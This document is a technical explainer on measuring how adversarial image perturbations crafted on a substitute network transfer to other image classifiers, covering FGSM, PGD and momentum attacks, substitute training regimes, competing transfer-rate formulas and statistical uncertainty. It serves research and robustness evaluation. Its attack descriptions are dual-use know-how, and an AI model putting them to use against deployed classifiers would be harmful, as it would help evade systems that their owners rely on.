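# Measuring how adversarial examples transfer to several classifiers when the substitute network's training is varied

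## What a transfer experiment is and why the substitute's training matters

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described adversarial examples in deep networks and reported that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different images. Researchers call this property transferability.

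Transferability lets an attacker work against a network without having access to it. The attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial examples on it, and submits them to the target network. The outcome depends on the attack algorithm and the two architectures. It also depends on how long the attacker trained the substitute, on what data, and with what regularization (methods that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). Most research has gone into the algorithm. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) remarked that few people had asked how to train a better substitute, despite the strong interest in transferability.

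### The perturbation and its budget

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses "adversarial image" for the output of any procedure that aims at a worst-case change, whether or not the network then misclassifies the image. Measuring transfer requires this usage because it involves counting how many attempts succeed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

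The attacker works within a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of the change. A digital colour image is a list of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. With 8 bits per number, each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every number in the image, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

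The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change and not the largest one. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Under an L2 budget of that size, the attacker could make that same faint shift, or could change three numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,069 alone. L2 budgets also mean little without the image size. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a much larger collection with 1,000 classes), the same uniform shift has an L2 norm of about 12.

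Kurakin and colleagues, like many later authors, give ε on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, while others use a scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 16 in one paper therefore normally means the same limit as 16/255 in another.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of the *n* numbers in an image by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every number by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum therefore grows with *n*, even though no number changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the sum rises by about 96*m*.

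### How gradient attacks work

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then changes the weights to reduce the loss. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, and changes the image to increase the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which perturbs an image in one step. The attacker adds ε to each pixel value where the gradient of the loss is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative, which uses the whole L∞ budget. This is the best possible attack on a linear model, but a deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient at the clean image can poorly predict the loss farther away.

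Iterated FGSM therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call projected gradient descent (PGD), the step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x*ᵗ is the image after *t* steps, *y* its true label, θ the network's weights, *J* the loss and α the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues, who call this the "basic iterative method", set α to one pixel level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, or ten steps when ε is 8. For an L2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

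The names PGD and iterated FGSM overlap in practice. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) distinguishes them by their starting point: PGD starts from a random point near the clean image and so needs the projection, whereas iterated FGSM starts at the clean image and, with α equal to ε divided by the number of steps, can never leave the budget. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

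Taking many steps can make adversarial examples transfer less well to other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that iterated FGSM follows one network's gradient so greedily that the image can end up at a peak of the loss specific to that network, which they compared to overfitting. To avoid this, they keep a running total of gradients. At each step the attacker multiplies the old total by a decay factor μ, adds the new gradient after scaling it to a standard size, and moves the image according to the sign of the total. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. Setting μ = 0 gives iterated FGSM.

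### Substitute and target

The substitute network is the one the attacker uses to make the adversarial examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, where they trained such a network to imitate a remotely hosted classifier. Many papers call it a "surrogate" or "source model" instead. A target classifier is a separately trained network on which the experimenter tests the finished examples. The attack uses only the substitute's gradients.

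Researchers have proposed several explanations for why an image altered to fool one network can also fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a direction that raises the loss of one tends to raise the loss of the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to non-robust features in the data, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses them then misleads both. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that transfer arises from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions.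 The concepts then overlap, so changing one disturbs others, and networks that learn from similar data develop similar overlaps. The evidence for this account comes mainly from synthetic settings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extended the tests to a real image classifier but had no way to control superposition there, so it could not show that superposition determines robustness outside toy models.

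In all of these accounts, transfer depends on what the substitute has in common with the target. Training determines what the substitute learns, so changing it can make the substitute's adversarial examples more or less effective against other classifiers, even if the architecture and the attack stay the same.

### The experiment from start to finish

The experimenter first picks an architecture for the substitute, such as ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. They train it under several training regimes, where a regime is everything about the training except the architecture. The random starting weights and image order also affect the result, so each regime needs several networks with different random seeds. Separately, the experimenter trains or downloads a set of target classifiers, preferably with a variety of architectures. This set, called the target panel, stays the same throughout.

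The experimenter then takes a fixed set of test images and runs the same attack, with the same budget, on every substitute, which produces one altered copy of each image per substitute. They check how many copies fool the substitute that produced them (the substitute success rate), since an example that fails there is unlikely to succeed on other models. Then they give every copy to every target and record the predicted labels. The transfer rate is the share of examples that a target misclassifies, though papers differ in which examples they count. The results go in a table with a row for each training regime and a column for each target, so each column shows how transfer to one target varies with the substitute's training.

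*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared sixteen training regimes on CIFAR-10, counting different strengths and combinations of the same methods separately, with three seeds for each. It tested untargeted and targeted examples on four targets of different architectures, at L∞ budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, giving 24 rates per regime. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used a similar but narrower design on ImageNet, comparing substitutes trained with and without adversarial training. It used 2,000 validation images, two from each class, and reported the targets' accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means more transfer.

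### What changes between training regimes

Training duration is the simplest thing to vary. Experimenters count it in epochs, each a full pass through the training images, and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Early stopping means using a checkpoint from before the end of training. Changing the duration can also change the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. Most schedules cut this rate sharply once or twice during training. In the standard CIFAR-10 schedule that Gubri and colleagues used, training lasts 150 epochs and the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value at epoch 50 and again at epoch 100. Checkpoints from epochs 49 and 55 therefore differ in learning rate as well as in duration.

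Weight decay keeps a network's weights small by adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The earliest transfer experiments varied the strength of this penalty, λ. In one cross-model test by Szegedy and colleagues, three of the six networks were linear classifiers that differed only in λ, set to 0.0001, 0.01 and 1.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) targets sharpness, which is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly, instead of the size of the weights. It is designed to find weights where the loss stays low everywhere within a radius ρ. At each update, the optimizer moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This requires one extra forward and backward pass. A related method, explicit gradient regularization, adds to the loss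 the squared length of its gradient with respect to the weights.

Penalties on input gradients aim to make the loss smooth with respect to the image, as these methods do with respect to the weights. A smooth loss is one whose gradient changes little when the image changes slightly. Input gradient regularization adds a penalty to the loss equal to the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image. Jacobian regularization does the same with the gradients of the class scores, taken before the network converts them to probabilities.

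Data augmentation changes the training images, and sometimes their labels:

- Mixup blends two images in a random proportion and blends their labels to match.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels.
- Cutout blanks out a random region and keeps the label.

Label smoothing softens the label without changing the image. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the true class gets a probability of 0.9 and each of the other nine gets about 0.011. Experimenters can vary the strength of each method. For example, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training samples that they applied Mixup to from 10% to 90%.

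In adversarial training, a network trains on adversarial examples made against its own current weights. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as two nested problems. An inner attack finds the perturbation within a training budget that raises the loss most, and an outer update changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Some versions mix in clean images; Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial examples. The training budget is separate from the budget of the later transfer attack, although papers often write ε for both. Zhang and colleagues define the training budget in the L2 norm and the attack budgets in the L∞ norm, so readers cannot compare them directly.

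### Why anyone measures this

One reason to run a transfer experiment is to judge the risk to a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. A pure transfer attack needs neither the weights nor any queries to the model, so practitioners "cannot rely on security by obscurity", as Gubri and colleagues put it. To estimate the risk, the owner has to attack the model using a substitute, and the estimate is only as good as that substitute. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) warned that the usual choice of worst case, a substitute with the target's own architecture and training procedure, is not the true worst case and gives misleading estimates. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) raises a similar concern about networks that detect manipulated media, where a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between the substitute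 and the target rather than a robust target.

The other reason to run a transfer experiment is to compare what different networks have learned. If examples transfer because two networks rely on the same patterns, the transfer rate gives some indication of how much they share, and Gubri and colleagues use it as a proxy for the similarity of internal representations. The proxy is indirect because the rate also rises with the strength of the attack and falls with the robustness of the target, so a comparison between substitutes is informative only if both stay fixed.

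The experiment measures how the transfer rate to each target changes when the substitute's training regime changes, with the architectures, the attack, the test images and the target panel held constant.

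## Defining the transfer rate and its uncertainty

Papers on transfer report a "transfer rate", "fooling rate" or "attack success rate", and they divide different counts by different totals. Rates from two papers may therefore measure different things. Even within one paper, the choice of total can change which training regime appears to produce examples that transfer better.

### The formulas in use

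For a fixed perturbation budget, nearly all of these rates depend on four facts about each test image: whether the substitute and the target each classify the clean image correctly, and whether each misclassifies the altered copy. Let *C*ₛ and *C*ₜ be the sets of images that the substitute and the target classify correctly when clean, and let *W*ₛ and *W*ₜ be the sets of images whose altered copies they misclassify. The symbol ∩ denotes the images common to the sets it joins, vertical bars denote the number of images in a set, and *n* is the number of test images.

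Kurakin and colleagues altered 1,000 randomly chosen images. They kept those that the substitute classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and measured what share of these the target misclassified:

$$R_{\text{conditional}} = \frac{|C_s \cap W_s \cap W_t|}{|C_s \cap W_s|}$$

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines a similar ratio called the "fooling rate". Its formula does not require the target to classify the clean image correctly, so an image that the target would have misclassified anyway can count as a transfer. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) excluded such images by including this requirement, *C*ₜ, in both the numerator and the denominator.

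Zhang and colleagues define success image by image. An attack succeeds if both networks are right on the clean image and both are wrong on the altered one. The probability of success is then a joint probability, which the experimenter estimates over all the images:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \frac{|C_s \cap C_t \cap W_s \cap W_t|}{n}$$

This rate cannot exceed the share of images that both networks classify correctly. If that share is 90%, a perfect attack scores 90%.

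Other papers count the target's errors whether or not the altered image fooled the substitute. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, start from the clean images that both networks classify correctly and report the share that the target gets wrong once they are altered, |*C*ₛ ∩ *C*ₜ ∩ *W*ₜ| / |*C*ₛ ∩ *C*ₜ|. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* requires only the target to classify the clean image correctly and uses |*C*ₜ ∩ *W*ₜ| / |*C*ₜ|. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) uses the share of all adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, |*W*ₜ| / *n*. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, use the same formula after discarding every image that any system in the comparison misclassifies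 when clean.

The target accuracy in *Defense That Attacks* is 1 − |*W*ₜ| / *n*. Without a filter on clean images, this figure mixes the attack's effect with mistakes that the networks were already making. For example, Kurakin and colleagues attacked one copy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with an iterative attack that pushes each image toward the class the network gives the lowest probability, and tested the altered images on a second copy. The conditional rate was 13%, but the second copy misclassified 32% of all the altered images. Since the first copy was right on about 78% of clean images and the attack fooled it almost every time, the conditional rate accounts for only about 10 of the 32 points (13% of 78%). The other 22 or so come from images that the first copy had misclassified before they were altered. A paper that reports target accuracy should therefore also give the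 target's clean accuracy on the same images.

For a targeted attack, the experimenter replaces "misclassifies" with "assigns to the class that the attacker chose". If *H*ₛ and *H*ₜ are the sets of images whose altered copies the substitute and target put in the chosen class, the conditional rate in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues becomes

$$R_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{|C_s \cap C_t \cap H_s \cap H_t|}{|C_s \cap C_t \cap H_s|}$$

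and the version without conditions is |*H*ₜ| / *n*. Targeted and untargeted rates can disagree about which adversarial examples are better. Inkawhich and colleagues computed both for the same targeted examples, which they made on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-19. One variant of their attack caused errors on 91.9% of images and hit the chosen class on 21.7%. Another caused fewer errors, 81.2%, but hit the chosen class more often, on 29.0%.

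Wang and colleagues also define a normalized rate, which is the transfer rate divided by the success rate of the same attack run directly on the target. Normalizing helps when comparing a fragile target with a robust one, but it does not change how training regimes rank on a single target, because every substitute's rate is divided by the same number.

### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

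Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 test images and compares a standard substitute with a heavily regularized one. For simplicity, both substitutes and the target correctly classify the same 900 clean images. The attack fools the standard substitute on 880 of them, and 440 of those altered images also fool the target. It fools the regularized substitute on only 600 of the 900, and 390 of those altered images also fool the target.

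| | Standard substitute | Regularized substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images that both networks classify correctly | 900 | 900 |
| Altered images that fool the substitute | 880 | 600 |
| Altered images that fool both networks | 440 | 390 |
| Substitute success rate (out of 900) | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| Conditional rate (out of 880 or 600) | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Images that fool both, out of 900 | 48.9% | 43.3% |
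| Joint rate, out of 1,000 | 44.0% | 39.0% |

The regularized substitute's conditional transfer rate is 15 points higher than the other substitute's, but its transfer rate over all 900 images is more than 5 points lower. The share of the 900 images that fool both the substitute and the target classifier equals the conditional rate times the substitute success rate. For the regularized substitute, that is 65% × 66.7%, or 43.3%.

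Regularized substitutes are especially prone to this reversal because many forms of regularization make a network harder to fool. At a given budget, the attack then succeeds mostly on images that the substitute classified correctly by a narrow margin. Other networks often find these images hard to classify too, so the target is more likely to fail on them however good the perturbation is. The conditional rate for a regularized substitute is therefore averaged over images that are easier to attack than those used for a standard substitute.

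Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues still prefer the conditional rate, arguing that a joint rate obscures the property of interest because it depends on the accuracy of both networks and on how well the attack works on the substitute. This is true, but conditioning on success changes which images enter the average. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks with a limit on how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. As they tightened the limit, the individual networks became more robust and the conditional rate between them rose. They attribute the rise to greater similarity between the networks and offer a theoretical bound in support. But the conditional rate would also rise if the attack succeeded on fewer, easier images, so it cannot by itself establish how much of the increase came from similarity. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which uses the same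 definition, cautions that a low transfer rate among the members of an ensemble does not necessarily make the ensemble more robust.

The denominator also matters when comparing attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples on one copy of Inception v3 and tested them on another, single-step FGSM had a conditional rate of 56%, against 46% for the basic iterative method. But the substitute misclassified 78% of the images altered by the iterative method and 65% of those altered by FGSM. Over all the images, the target's error rate was 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative method, a gap of one point instead of ten.

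The problem matters little if the attack fools every substitute almost every time. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, the two attacks fooled the networks that produced the examples on an average of 99.78% and 99.96% of images, so counting only the examples that fooled the substitute would have barely changed the transfer rates. The problem is worst with small budgets and with substitutes that are strongly regularized or adversarially trained.

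Both denominators are valid because they describe different attackers. As Kurakin and colleagues point out, the conditional rate is the error rate an attacker would achieve by first checking each example on the substitute and submitting only those that work there. Such an attacker would prefer the regularized substitute in the example above, if any image will do. An attacker who needs a particular image misclassified cannot discard the failures, and would do better with the standard substitute.

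Counting only examples that fool the substitute can also miss some transfers, because an example that does not fool the substitute can still fool the target, especially if the substitute is the more robust of the two. In the worked example, the regularized substitute resisted the attack on 300 images and the standard one on 20. If 80 of those 300 altered images and 5 of the 20 fooled the target, the target's total errors would be 470 for the regularized substitute and 445 for the standard one, putting the regularized substitute ahead again.

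One remedy is to compare substitutes only on images where the attack fooled all of them. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) does this with four source models. This gives every model the same denominator, but limits the comparison to images on which the most robust model failed. The rates on this common set also can't be computed from the totals in a results table. If the 600 images on which the attack fooled the regularized substitute all lie among the 880 for the standard one, the standard substitute's 440 transfers could include anywhere from 160 to 440 of those 600 images. Its rate on the common set would then be between 27% and 73%, so the regularized substitute's 65% could be much higher or somewhat lower.

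For comparisons between training regimes, the safest main figure is the target's error rate on adversarial versions of the images that the target and all the substitutes classify correctly when clean. This keeps the denominator fixed and does not discard any transfers. The experimenter should also report the substitute's success rate and the number of images whose adversarial versions fool both the substitute and the target, so that readers can recover the conditional and joint rates.

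### Measuring the smallest distortion that transfers

Success rates also depend on the budget, and a substitute that is ahead at 4/255 may be behind at 16/255. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, propose measuring the distance at which the target fails. The attacker uses the substitute to find a direction *u* in which to change the image *x*, then moves along it until the target misclassifies the result:

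$$d = \min\{\delta : G(x + \delta u) \neq y\}$$

Here *G*(*x*) is the target's predicted class and *y* is the true label. Maho and colleagues scale *u* so that *d* equals the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. This makes *d* a typical change per value on a scale from 0 to 255. Plotting the share of images with *d* below each distortion budget gives the success rate at every budget.

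They then place the substitute on a scale between two reference attacks on the same target. The better reference is a white-box attack, which uses the target's own gradients, and the weaker one is a black-box attack, which only sees the classes that the target predicts. Their score is the area between the transfer curve and the black-box curve, divided by the area between the white-box and black-box curves. For a finite set of images it simplifies to a ratio of mean distortions:

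$$T = \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{black}} - \bar{d}_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{black}} - \bar{d}_{\text{white}}}$$

A score of 1 means the substitute's directions work as well as the target's own gradients, 0 means they work no better than the black-box attack, and a negative score means they work worse. Maho and colleagues tested 48 models on 100 ImageNet images and found that negative scores were common. Against one target, the white-box attack reached a 50% success rate at a distortion of 0.19, and the black-box attack reached it at 9.7. An attacker who picked a substitute for that target at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack.

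They object that success rates make robust substitutes look better than they are. Fooling a robust network takes a large perturbation, and a large perturbation will fool any weaker network even if its direction is poor. The objection applies most strongly to attacks that stop as soon as they fool the substitute, since these make larger perturbations on robust networks. An attack such as PGD, which usually uses most of a fixed perturbation budget on any network, gives robust substitutes less of this advantage.

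Distortion is also useful for comparing training regimes because the substitute supplies only a direction, so its own success rate does not enter the calculation and cannot reverse the ranking. But finding *d* requires repeated queries to the target, which a pure transfer attacker cannot make. For substitutes tested on the same target, the values from the two reference attacks are constant, so ranking by *T* is the same as ranking by mean distortion. Because the score depends on a mean, a few images that need unusually large distortions can shift it. An experimenter can also report the median to check that outliers did not produce the result.

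### Uncertainty from the choice of images

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different rate. If the rate is *p* and its denominator contains *n* images, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a transfer rate of 50% measured on 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 percentage points. It is ±9.8 points with 100 images, ±2.2 with 2,000, and ±0.4 with ImageNet's full validation set of 50,000. Halving the interval requires four times as many images.

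In this formula, *n* is the number of images in the denominator, which for a conditional rate is smaller than the number attacked. In the worked example, the regularized substitute's 65% is calculated from 600 images and has an interval of ±3.8 points. The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%, where many targeted rates lie. If none of 1,000 examples reaches the chosen class, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although a true rate of up to about 0.3% is compatible with that result. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, is more reliable at these extremes.

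### Comparing two substitutes on the same images

If the same test images go through both substitutes, the experimenter can compare the results image by image. Some images fool the target whichever substitute the attacker used, and some never do. Neither group says anything about which substitute is better. The difference between the rates depends entirely on the images that fool the target with one substitute's perturbation but not with the other's. If *b* images transfer only from the first substitute and *c* only from the second, the difference and its standard error are

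$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the worked example with 900 images, an image counts as a transfer if its adversarial version fools both the target and the substitute used to craft it. The standard substitute has 440 transfers and the regularized one 390, a difference of 5.6 points. If the two sets of results came from different images, the 95% interval for the difference would be ±4.6 points. Suppose instead that both sets use the same images and that 340 of them transfer from both substitutes. Then *b* = 100 images transfer only from the standard substitute and *c* = 50 only from the regularized one, and the interval narrows to ±2.6 points. The corresponding significance test, McNemar's test, gives (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 16.7, which is above the 3.84 threshold for the 5% level.

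This calculation requires both rates to be computed over the same set of images. Two conditional rates are computed over different sets, and many images appear in only one of them. An experimenter can instead use the bootstrap to find an interval for their difference, by drawing 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, recomputing both rates, and doing this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting differences forms the interval. Either method requires a record of each network's prediction for each image, so these records are worth publishing along with the totals.

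### Why the seed is the unit of replication

A paired test on two networks can show that those networks differ in transfer rate, but not that their training regimes do, because two networks trained under the same regime with different random seeds will also have different transfer rates. A claim about a regime is about the networks it tends to produce, and a single network is only one sample of these.

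If an experimenter trains *k* substitutes under a regime and tests them all on the same *n* images, the variance of their average transfer rate is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\bar{R}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{n}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variance between seeds and the variance between images. More images shrink only the second term. Suppose that the transfer rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, which is the order of the error bars that Zhang and colleagues report for ordinary training. With one network, a rate near 50% and 1,000 images, the standard error is 3.4 points. Raising the number of images to 50,000 reduces it only to 3.0. Five networks on the original 1,000 images bring it down to about 2.1.

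The seed variances of two regimes add when we estimate the difference between them. In this example, with one network per regime, the 95% interval for the difference would be ±8.3 points even with an unlimited supply of images. The interval from the paired test on images would be close to zero, so the experimenter could report a highly significant result that a second pair of seeds might reverse.

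Kurakin and colleagues included two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training images. With the basic iterative method, the conditional transfer rates from the two copies to the same third network were 45% and 40%. If the copies had been trained under different regimes, a reader might have attributed the five-point gap to training. The third network's error rates over all the altered images were 50% and 51%, with the two copies ranked in the opposite order, which suggests that most of the gap was noise.

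The sound procedure is to compute one rate for each seed and treat those rates as the data. Using few seeds widens the confidence interval considerably, because the experimenter also has to estimate the spread from them. The 95% interval for a regime's average is ±2.5 times the standard deviation between seeds with three seeds, and ±1.2 times with five. A "±" in a results table may denote the standard deviation, the standard error or a 95% interval. With three seeds, the "±" value for a 95% interval is more than four times the standard error, so a paper needs to state which one it reports.

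Testing the same substitutes on more targets does not add replicates either. If one seed produces an unusually good substitute, its rates are likely to be high on every target. Three seeds tested on four targets give twelve rates but only three independently trained substitutes. Similarly, *Defense That Attacks* averages over 32 pairs of networks for each combination of training types, but each set of 32 pairs includes only four substitutes.

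### Uncertainty from the choice of targets

If the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about classifiers outside the panel, the targets are a sample too. For a claim limited to the panel, the experimenter can treat the targets as fixed, which leaves the images and seeds as the only sources of uncertainty. For a broader claim, a handful of targets is weak evidence. Suppose two training regimes were equally effective, and each target independently had an even chance of showing a higher transfer rate for either one. Four targets would then all agree 12.5% of the time. It takes six to bring that chance below 5%, and more if some targets resemble one another. An average over the panel can also hide disagreement between targets, so the results should include each target's rate.

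*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* offers a way to calculate intervals when the same networks serve as both substitutes and targets. Its 60 detectors form 3,540 ordered pairs, but each detector appears in 118 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The authors therefore use the jackknife, a method that measures how much an estimate changes when part of the data is missing. They delete one detector at a time, both as substitute and as target, and recompute the whole estimate. If there are *G* detectors, and Δ₍₋g₎ is the estimate without detector *g*, the standard error is

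$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\Delta_{(-g)} - \bar{\Delta}\right)^2}$$

where the bar denotes the average of the *G* estimates. Under one of the two attacks, sharing an architecture raised the transfer rate by 22.3 points, with a 95% interval from 18.9 to 25.8. The authors trained every configuration only once, however, and acknowledge that they could not measure how much the results would vary with the training seed.

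They also corrected for the number of hypotheses, which matters when a study makes many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give 24 rates for each of 15 alternatives to standard training, or 360 possible comparisons with the baseline on CIFAR-10 alone. If none of the alternatives had any effect, testing each comparison at the 5% level would produce about 18 significant differences on average. To guard against this, Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest of *m* p-values by *m*, the next smallest by *m* − 1 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that would fall below the one before it to match it. In the deepfake study, which had 19 tests, transfer from one family of architectures to another was 2.3 points lower than in the reverse direction. The ordinary 95% interval, from 0.1 to 4.5 points, excluded zero, but the adjusted p-value was 0.28.

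## Choosing the targets, the images and the attack

A transfer rate depends on the target classifiers, the images and the attack. Keeping all three the same for every training regime makes the comparison fair, but not necessarily informative. An unlucky choice can give two very different regimes nearly equal rates, or produce a difference that disappears on other targets.

### What a panel of targets can establish

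Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and DenseNet, pass small learned filters across an image. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. Some panels of target classifiers also include defended targets, which have some protection against adversarial examples. Published panels vary in how many of these kinds they include.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* attacks five convolutional networks: ResNet-18, SENet-18, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-121. Its substitutes are separately trained copies of the same architectures. With a ResNet-18 substitute at its lowest validation loss, iterated FGSM on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to between 21.6% and 24.4% on four of the targets and to 35.4% on GoogLeNet. The ResNet-18 target was among the four, so sharing the substitute's architecture gave no visible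 advantage. A result that holds for all five targets supports a claim about convolutional networks, but transformers may behave differently.

Gubri and colleagues used ten targets for each dataset. Late in the training of their ImageNet substitute, transfer to most targets declined, but transfer to the two vision transformers stayed level. An average over all ten targets would have hidden this exception. Two transformers are too few to show whether it applies to transformers in general.

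Zhang and colleagues used four target classifiers for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Using two datasets let them check whether an effect of the substitute's training depends on the images.

*Defense That Attacks* pairs four small substitutes with larger targets of eight architectures, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. Several targets belong to the same architecture family as a substitute, so transfer within a family can be compared with transfer between families. Which substitute's examples transfer better can depend on the target's family. With normal training throughout, examples from DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of its relative DenseNet-201 to about 8%, compared with 34% for examples from the small transformer ViT-Tiny. On the larger transformer ViT-Base, accuracy was 53% with examples from DenseNet-121 and 34% with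 examples from ViT-Tiny. The average for each substitute therefore depends on how many of its relatives are among the targets. ViT-Base is the only transformer among the eight architectures, so any conclusion about transformer targets is based on one architecture.

The 2026 benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* has the broadest of these panels, with four convolutional networks, four transformer-type networks and five defended targets. One defended target is an adversarially trained network. Another uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the perturbation before classification.

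Most of the benchmark's experiments use ResNet-50 as the only substitute, but its ensemble attacks use several. The "Base" row gives results for a simple ensemble attack that averages the predictions of all four convolutional networks.

| Group | Success rate on each network (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | ResNet-50 99.4, VGG-16 100.0, MobileNet-v2 99.9, Inception-v3 99.5 | 99.7 |
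| Undefended transformer-type targets | ViT 32.2, PiT 52.6, Visformer 67.5, Swin 65.3 | 54.4 |
| Defended targets | Adversarially trained 43.4, HGD 63.0, randomized smoothing 31.4, NRP 93.8, DiffPure 20.6 | 50.4 |

The benchmark prints an average of 66.8% for this row. That figure covers all 13 networks, including the four on which the attack made the examples. The average over the nine actual targets is

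$$\frac{13 \times 66.8 - (99.4 + 100.0 + 99.9 + 99.5)}{9} \approx 52.2$$

Even 52.2% is close to the figure for only a few of the targets. The undefended transformers range from 32.2% to 67.5%, and the defended targets from 20.6% to 93.8%. The row also contains no evidence about transfer to undefended convolutional networks, because all four are substitutes.

Counting the substitute as a target can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the benchmark, the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, which modifies an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it, has an average success rate of 48.1%. The Meta-Transfer Attack, which trains a new network as its substitute, averages 47.0%. The first average includes a 100% success rate on ResNet-50, the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack's own substitute. ResNet-50 is a real target for the Meta-Transfer Attack, which has a success rate of 68.7% on it. Over the other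 12 networks, the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack averages 43.7% and the Meta-Transfer Attack averages 45.2%, so the attack with the specially trained substitute ranks higher.

A results table should show the attack's success rate on each target, with its rate on the substitute in a separate column. Authors who also want a summary can average the rates within each kind of target first and then across kinds, so that convolutional networks don't outweigh transformers just because there are more of them.

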